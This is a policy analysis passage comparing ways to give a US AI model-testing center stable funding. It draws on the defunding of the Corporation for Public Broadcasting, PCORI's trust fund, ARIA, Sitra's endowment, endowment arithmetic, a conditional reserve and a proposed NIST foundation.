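Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) in 1967 as a private nonprofit that passed federal money to public television and radio stations. The commission that proposed it wanted to fund it with a tax on television sets, so that its income would not depend on yearly spending bills, but Congress chose to use those bills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025), Congress began approving the money two years ahead in 1975, after President Gerald Ford had proposed five. Supporters of advance funding wanted to help producers plan long projects and make it harder for members of Congress to use each year's budget to pressure programs.

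The March 2025 law that funded NIST for fiscal 2025 also gave CPB $535 million for fiscal 2027. Congress had already approved the same amount for fiscal 2026.

For a while, the advance money protected CPB from the White House acting alone. In April 2025 the White House tried to dismiss three of CPB's five directors, and in May Trump ordered an end to federal support for the broadcasters NPR and PBS. CPB went to court over the dismissals, and the directors refused to leave. Trump needed Congress to take the money back, and on June 3 he asked it to cancel both years' funds, nearly $1.1 billion, on the grounds that public media were biased and an unnecessary expense. The Senate approved the cancellation by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213 (Fortune, 2025). Two members of either chamber could have reversed the result by switching sides. Trump signed the *Rescissions Act of 2025* (U.S.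 Congress, 2025) on July 24, 51 days after his request and four months after Congress had approved the 2027 money.

On July 31, Senate appropriators advanced a bill with no money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), and the next day CPB announced that it would close (Poynter, 2025). Its board voted unanimously on December 10 to dissolve the corporation (Washington Examiner, *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting*, 2026).

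Advance funding may even have made CPB easier to close. The Senate can approve a request to cancel money by a simple majority, while an ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate. If CPB had been funded yearly, its opponents would have had to keep it out of the autumn stopgap and then out of the full-year law, and the minority party could have bargained over both. Ford's five-year version would not have helped, because Congress can cancel five years of money in a single vote, just as it can cancel two years.

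The stations fared better than CPB. In fiscal 2024, CPB's station grants made up about 10.6 percent of public television's revenue and 6.0 percent of public radio's, and most of the rest came from donors, sponsors, universities and states. In *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, Folkenflik (2026) describes layoffs and anxiety at stations a year later, but also a surge of donations. South Dakota's public broadcaster laid off the host Lori Walsh and canceled her show, then brought her back as a podcaster with listeners' money. A testing body would find it harder to replace government money with donations, because few people would donate to a cyber range and the companies that might are the ones it tests.

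Advance money solves the problem of a late budget, but it would have done little for the US center this autumn. If Congress had funded the center one year ahead, it would have set the fiscal 2027 amount in January 2026, when the appropriations committees were allowing up to $10 million. The center would have started the year with about what the stopgap gives it now. With CPB's two-year lead, Congress would have set the amount in March 2025, when the center had no designated funding and the administration had little interest in it.

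### A ten-year trust fund for medical research

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) pays for studies that compare how well medical treatments work. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the institute and a trust fund to pay for it. For fiscal 2010 to 2019, the fund's money came from the Treasury, fees on health insurance plans, and transfers from Medicare's trust funds. The law appropriated the Treasury's share for the whole period, so Congress did not have to appropriate it again each year.

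That protection lasted for the full ten years, but the fund was due to expire on September 30, 2019, and Congress had not agreed on a renewal. Congress extended it twice for short periods before renewing it that December for another ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029*. PCORI therefore spent the autumn of 2019 waiting for stopgaps, much as a yearly-funded agency does. An institute that pays for studies lasting several years can also commit less money to new ones as its funding's end date approaches, so it can plan comfortably for only about nine years in each ten.

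In the renewal, Congress also ended the Medicare transfers and, according to AAMC, an association of medical schools, raised the Treasury's contribution in exchange. The law sets that contribution for each year, rising from about $275 million in fiscal 2020 to about $400 million in fiscal 2029, or roughly 4 percent a year. This suits medical research, where costs rise fairly steadily.

PCORI gets only 80 percent of the fund. Friends of PCORI Reauthorization, a coalition of its supporters, says the other 20 percent goes to two parts of the federal health department, the larger of which is the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. PCORI is a nonprofit outside the government, and the head of the Government Accountability Office, not the president, appoints most of its board. The agency is an ordinary federal office, and it lost a large share of its staff in the health department's layoffs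 of 2025. Both received money from the same protected fund, so the fund cannot be the reason only the agency suffered. The comparison is imperfect, because the agency also relied on yearly appropriations for much of its budget. If Congress gave the US center a trust fund but left it inside the Commerce Department, the center would resemble the agency more than PCORI.

### ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky scientific projects, several of them in AI. It opened in January 2023 with about £800 million promised over five years. In the June 2025 spending review, the government promised it at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025).

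The science department published ARIA's yearly budgets that October (DSIT, 2025). It planned £184 million for 2025–26, then £1,220 million over the four years of the settlement, split into £220 million, £300 million, £300 million and £400 million. The yearly budget would more than double, growing by an average of about 21 percent a year.

Parliament also gave ARIA a ten-year legal mandate, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*. The mandate makes ARIA hard to abolish but does not set its budget, so ministers could keep it open with very little to spend. DSIT called its figures "a guide" and kept the freedom to move money between programs. ARIA's £220.0 million for 2026–27 still went to Parliament in the department's yearly Estimate. The department was being broken up less than nine months after it published the plan. The promise has held so far because two governments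 of different parties wanted ARIA to grow.

ARIA's multi-year funding has let it change its AI programs quickly, without asking Parliament for a new budget each time. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes "bold revisions" to keep the programs up to date with the technology. ARIA redirected parts of a program on provably safe AI, doubled its funding for cheaper AI computing, and announced £50 million in February 2026 for a laboratory where startups can test new hardware.

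ARIA spends mostly through grants and contracts, so a manager can end one project and start another within a few months. It had 86 staff in March 2026 and had committed more than £500 million. A testing body is less flexible because most of its value is in its own specialists, and a biologist can't do a network security expert's job when the money moves. Even so, a multi-year sum with few restrictions would help a testing body move money from a test that is no longer useful to a new one.

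### Sitra

Finland's Parliament founded Sitra in 1967 to study the country's future and pay for new ideas. Parliament and the Bank of Finland gave it about €84 million in capital over time. At the end of 2025 its investments were worth €1,040 million, up from €986 million a year earlier, according to Sitra's *A Promise for the Future* (2026). They earned 9.6 percent in 2025. Sitra takes no tax money from the state budget, so a late budget or a cabinet quarrel does not stop its work.

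The endowment also lets Sitra commit large sums on its own timetable. In 2025 it set aside €50 million over three years to help public services use AI and data, and €150 million over about five years for funds that invest in Finnish companies.

Although Sitra is funded by its investments, it still cut staff. In spring 2025 it ended 25 contracts and reduced its support staff by almost 40 percent. It expects its domestic staff to be about a third smaller at the end of 2026 than in 2024. The main aim was to free money for grants, which will rise from €8 million in 2025 to about €25 million a year in 2027 and 2028. Investments can also lose value. Sitra's lost 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and were worth €1,027 million on March 31.

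Liinamaa (2025), in *Budjettiriihen, TAE:n ja JTS 2026-2029:n T&K-rahoitusta koskevat päätökset*, sets out a Finnish government plan to count Sitra's research spending toward the state's own research funding target from 2027. The state could then spend about €15 million less that year and still meet its target. Sitra would lose nothing, but Finnish research as a whole would gain less from Sitra's endowment. Similarly, a ministry could cut its own AI testing budget because an endowed testing body already covered the subject.

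### What an endowment would cost

To pay for a body forever, an endowment has to grow as fast as the body's costs. Call the first year's spending S, the yearly return on investments r, and the yearly growth in costs g. The bill due n years from now is S(1 + g)^(n − 1), and to pay it the fund needs S(1 + g)^(n − 1) / (1 + r)^n today. Adding up those amounts for every future year gives a simple total:

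Endowment needed = S / (r − g)

This works only if r is greater than g. If costs grow as fast as the investments or faster, paying each year's bill takes at least as much money today as paying the previous year's, so the total has no limit.

The administration has asked for $28.0 million a year for the US center. The table shows the endowment that would pay for it at a 5 percent return.

| Yearly growth in costs | Endowment needed |
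|---|---|
| 0% | $560 million |
| 2% | $933 million |
| 3% | $1.4 billion |
| 4% | $2.8 billion |
| 5% or more | No finite sum is enough |

At 2 percent growth, for instance, $933 million would earn about $46.7 million in the first year. The center would spend $28.0 million, and the remaining $18.7 million would increase the fund by 2 percent, matching the growth in costs. The formula assumes that the center pays its bills at the end of each year. If it paid at the start, it would need one more year's money up front, for a total of $588 million if costs stayed flat.

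Five percent may be optimistic after inflation. Sitra reports an average return of 6.0 percent a year over the past five years, but only 2.7 percent in real terms. If the center's costs rose with inflation and its fund earned the same real return as Sitra's, the fund would need about $1.04 billion. At that return, Sitra can spend about €28 million a year without shrinking its capital in real terms. The grants it plans for 2027 and 2028 would use most of that, not counting staff costs.

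Congress could afford $560 million, since it gave NIST more than that in earmarks for fiscal 2026 alone. But the sum is about 51 times the center's current annual budget, and few members would give that much to a body that Congress has not yet written into law. The government would also have to borrow the money, and at 4 percent interest the Treasury would pay $22.4 million a year. The investments would therefore save taxpayers little, and would lose money in a bad year. Nearly all the benefit would come from making the center independent of the yearly vote.

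### When costs rise faster than returns

AI testing costs could rise much faster than the value of any investment. The table shows how much Congress would have to set aside now to cover five years of costs that start at $28.0 million and grow by 50 percent a year. In this example, each year's money is spent at the start of that year and the rest earns 5 percent a year.

| Year | Cost that year | Needed now |
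|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.0 million | $28.0 million |
| 2 | $42.0 million | $40.0 million |
| 3 | $63.0 million | $57.1 million |
| 4 | $94.5 million | $81.6 million |
| 5 | $141.8 million | $116.6 million |
| Total | $369 million | $323 million |

The fund would be empty after five years, and the sixth year would cost about $213 million. Covering ten years of costs growing at that rate would take about $2.25 billion today. A $560 million endowment could pay for the center forever if costs stayed flat, but with that growth it would run out early in the seventh year.

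Costs are unlikely to grow at a 50 percent rate forever, and some, such as the price of a run on the UK institute's hardest cyber range, have fallen. But a few years of rapid growth are quite plausible. The administration wants to raise the center's budget by 155 percent in one year.

In Britain, a fixed funding plan has already fallen behind. In the October 2025 table that showed ARIA's budget doubling, DSIT allocated the UK institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". Less than a year later, the Treasury promised it another £120 million, equal to half the £240 million planned for those four years. The plan gave the institute a minimum budget, but ministers had to decide separately to increase it. Protected money can keep a testing body open and its staff employed, but it can't keep up with fast-rising costs unless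 someone adds to it.

### A fixed base with a reserve

A cheaper design would combine a steady base with a reserve for growth. Congress might fund the center at $28 million one year ahead and put another $50 million into a separate no-year account, which the center could use only under certain conditions. Together they would cost $78 million at the start, about a seventh of the endowment.

The reserve would cover rising costs only temporarily. If the base stayed flat and costs grew by 50 percent a year, the center would be $14 million short in the second year and $35 million short in the third. The reserve would cover both shortfalls with $1 million left over. In the fourth year the gap would be $66.5 million, and Congress would have to raise the base or accept less testing. At 20 percent growth, the reserve would last until the fifth year.

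Congress did something like this for disease outbreaks in fiscal 2019, when it created a reserve that the health secretary can use in a public health emergency or when one seems likely. The health department drew $105 million from it in early 2020, weeks before Congress passed its first covid spending law. The money was useful because Congress had approved it before anyone knew which disease it would be for.

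The conditions are the hard part. Congress could release money when any of these happened:

- The fiscal year began without a full-year budget.
- The number of frontier launches passed the number that the center had planned for.
- The best models solved the center's hardest test in nearly every run.

The test condition would have been met in Britain this autumn, when two models beat the Zero Energy range in every completed run. But testers who gained money whenever models beat a test would have a reason to build easy tests, so someone outside the center should confirm the result. If the law counted launches instead, $10 million could depend on a fraction of a point, the margin by which Kimi K3 missed the cutoff, and no law should allow that. Releasing the money in small amounts would reduce the damage from a bad measurement.

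Who controls the release of the money also matters. If the Commerce secretary has to approve each release, a secretary who dislikes testing can refuse. An automatic release, with notice to Congress, would be safer for the center, but nobody could stop it when the measure was plainly wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to release the money after 15 days unless the secretary objected in writing and gave reasons to both appropriations committees. OMB would still control apportionment, so the law would need a deadline for that too.

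Reserve money would pay quickly for contractors and computing, but hiring testers would still take months, and a hiring freeze could stop it. The law could authorize a number of extra posts in advance so that managers would have candidates ready.

A large unspent reserve would also attract Congress's attention. *H. R. 4*, the law that canceled CPB's money, took $15 million in uncommitted funds from the United States Institute of Peace. Congress can cancel money still in the Treasury much more easily than it can recover money already paid out. This is a good reason to keep the reserve small, and perhaps to hold part of it outside the government.

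### A private foundation for NIST

A bill before Congress, the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act (U.S. Congress, *H. R. 2582*, 2025), would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology that could hold such money. The foundation would raise private and charitable funds for NIST's work. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on April 1, 2025. Congress has already authorized similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agriculture and energy departments, according to Senator Coons's office.

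An earlier version of the bill advanced in the House in June 2024 (Brazille, 2024, *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House*). Stevens said then that recent budgets had not fully funded NIST's work. The present bill will expire with this Congress in January unless it passes first.

The government's contribution would be small, and anything more would have to come from donors. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation, according to PolicyRisk's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act*. The upper figure is about 11 percent of the US center's current budget, and the foundation would serve all of NIST.

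The foundation would probably help the center most with staffing. It could pay for fellowships, travel, training and health insurance for guest researchers, who work at NIST without being federal employees. Like researchers on loan from universities, they would not need federal posts, which would help during a hiring freeze. The foundation could not solve the pay problem for the center's own staff, because federal law generally bars outside groups from adding to a federal employee's salary.

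The foundation could also hold an endowment. A gift of $560 million could pay for the equivalent of the center's requested budget, and neither a stopgap nor a rescission would interrupt that funding. But many of the people who could give that much made their money in AI. NIH faced a similar conflict of interest with a $100 million trial of moderate drinking, which it stopped in 2018 after finding that its staff had sought funding from the alcohol industry. Five drinks companies had pledged nearly $68 million through NIH's foundation, and NIH's reviewers concluded that the trial's design favored a finding that drinking was beneficial.

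An AI developer that paid for the center's fellows would have a similar interest in what they tested and how. The foundation could refuse money from companies whose models the center tests, and from their large shareholders, but it would then lose many of its most likely donors. It could more safely use developers' money for NIST's general work on measurement and raise money for testing their models from other sources.

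Even if the foundation's funding were free of conflicts of interest, it would not determine who runs the tests. Unless the foundation built its own testing team, its fellows would still work under NIST's director and the Commerce secretary, who could end their access to the building.

### The case for a yearly vote

Critics of protected funding argue that elected members should decide each year how to spend public money. If a body does poor work or its purpose disappears, they can stop paying for it without having to pass a law against it. Partly for this reason, some members of Congress wanted to end CPB's advance funding years before Congress ended CPB. The US Constitution had already applied the same idea to the army, which Congress may not fund for more than two years at a time.

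The argument is especially strong for AI testing. Testers see companies' unreleased products and keep some findings secret, so the public has few ways to judge their work. The technology also changes so fast that a sensible plan from 2023 could be a waste of money in 2028. Protected funding may come with less openness, too. Parliament exempted ARIA from Britain's freedom of information law, which annoyed many journalists and some MPs.

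But a yearly vote does not guarantee close scrutiny. The fiscal 2026 law gives NIST's research one lump sum, so members of Congress could not have learned from voting on it whether the US center tested models in time.

Supervision without a vote on money can be just as thin. Members of the Finnish Parliament sit on the board that approves Sitra's accounts, and Sitra reports to Parliament every year. Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 57/2026 vp* (2026) records a debate of about eight minutes on Sitra's latest report, held on the evening of May 28, 2026. The only speakers were the chairman of Sitra's supervisory board and Vesa Kallio, who said he had stayed partly so that the chairman would not have to address an empty chamber. Kallio asked Sitra to pay more attention to eastern Finland. Parliament then sent the report to a committee, which may have examined it more thoroughly.

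Legislatures also keep more control than critics claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that Congress may fund the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve's earnings without a yearly vote. The next year, Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw. Congress also took back the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's money in seven weeks.

Protected funding shifts the burden of winning a majority from a body's supporters to its opponents. When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the office's supporters needed a majority at every stage to restore its money. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting had protected funding, so its opponents needed a majority in both chambers to take the money away, and they won by three votes in each. Whether that extra hurdle is fair depends on how useful the body is. For a testing body whose staff take years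 to assemble, it seems reasonable to place the burden on opponents, as long as the protected sum is modest and legislators hold a hearing on the body's results every year. Anything above that sum, such as a second reserve after the first has run out, should need a vote.
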